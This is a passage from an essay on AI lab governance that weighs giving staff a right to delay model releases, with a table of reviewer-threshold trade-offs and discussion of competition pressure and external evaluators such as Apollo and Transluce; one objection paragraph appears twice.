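Omar's best chance is to combine two of these routes. An evaluator that already had access to the model could confirm the fault in a few days and report it straight to the directors. They would then have a finding from someone other than the managers who want to launch. Transluce's agreement allows something like this, except that OpenAI chose which models it can examine.

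### Should staff have the power to delay?

One objection to giving staff a say is that nobody elected them. *AI's rebellion phase* (Fried and Mills, 2026) relays a report that a "small cadre" of elite researchers already challenges executives and shapes policy at the leading labs, and that any deal with the government would have to satisfy them too. Some of these researchers are among the best-paid scientists in the world, and they may have little in common with the public that will live with the results.

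One objection to giving staff a formal say is that nobody elected them. Nobody elected the executives either, but they answer to a board and, in theory, to the law. A better reply is that some staff already have power, because rivals would readily hire them, and these researchers can use it on any subject, including elections. A formal right to delay a release on stated safety grounds would be narrower, and it would also cover testers whom no rival is trying to hire.

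Staff may also be wrong or disagree. Scolese and O'Connor objected to a shuttle flight that returned safely. Its safe return doesn't prove they misjudged the risk, but a rule that let any objector ground the shuttle would have grounded it often. How much these errors and disagreements matter depends on how many people must object to stop a release. Suppose seven reviewers judge each release independently, and each objects to 60% of the dangerous releases and, by mistake, to 10% of the safe ones.

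| Objections needed for a delay | Dangerous releases delayed | Safe releases delayed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 7 | 99.8% | 52% |
| 2 of 7 | 98% | 15% |
| 4 of 7 | 71% | 0.3% |

If any one person could delay a release, half of the lab's harmless products would be held up, while requiring a majority would let through more than a quarter of the dangerous ones. Requiring two people would catch nearly as many dangerous products as requiring one, and would delay far fewer harmless ones. Real reviewers see the same data and share blind spots, so the true figures would be worse. Even so, the calculation suggests that a lab whose staff disagree should choose the threshold carefully rather than give them no right to delay a release.

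Competition is the objection that worries the labs most. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause if its models' abilities far outran its safety research. An executive said unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". The argument is that if the careful lab falls behind, less careful ones will set the pace, and the delay will have made nobody safer.

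The risk of wrongly holding back a safe model is a serious argument against an indefinite veto but a much weaker one against a short delay. If a lab released ten safe models a year under the two-person rule, it would wrongly hold back one or two of them. At two weeks each, that comes to about three weeks of delay, spread over several products. American frontier labs are often a few months apart, so a lab could usually accept that delay, except when it is racing a particular rival to launch.

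Reasoning about marginal risk also has a flaw when every lab uses it. If each of five labs adds two percentage points to the chance of a disaster, each can truthfully say that its contribution is small, but together they have added about ten. The staff of one lab can't fix this by themselves, because it takes an agreement among the labs or a law that binds them all.

OpenAI has resisted the legal route. According to Faisal, its position is that the government lacks the expertise to evaluate frontier models, and that companies can keep themselves safe by hosting organisations such as Apollo. The government may well lack that expertise today. But a nuclear regulator can refuse to license a reactor until it has seen the evidence it asked for, whereas if OpenAI refuses Apollo's next request for access, Apollo can only say so publicly.
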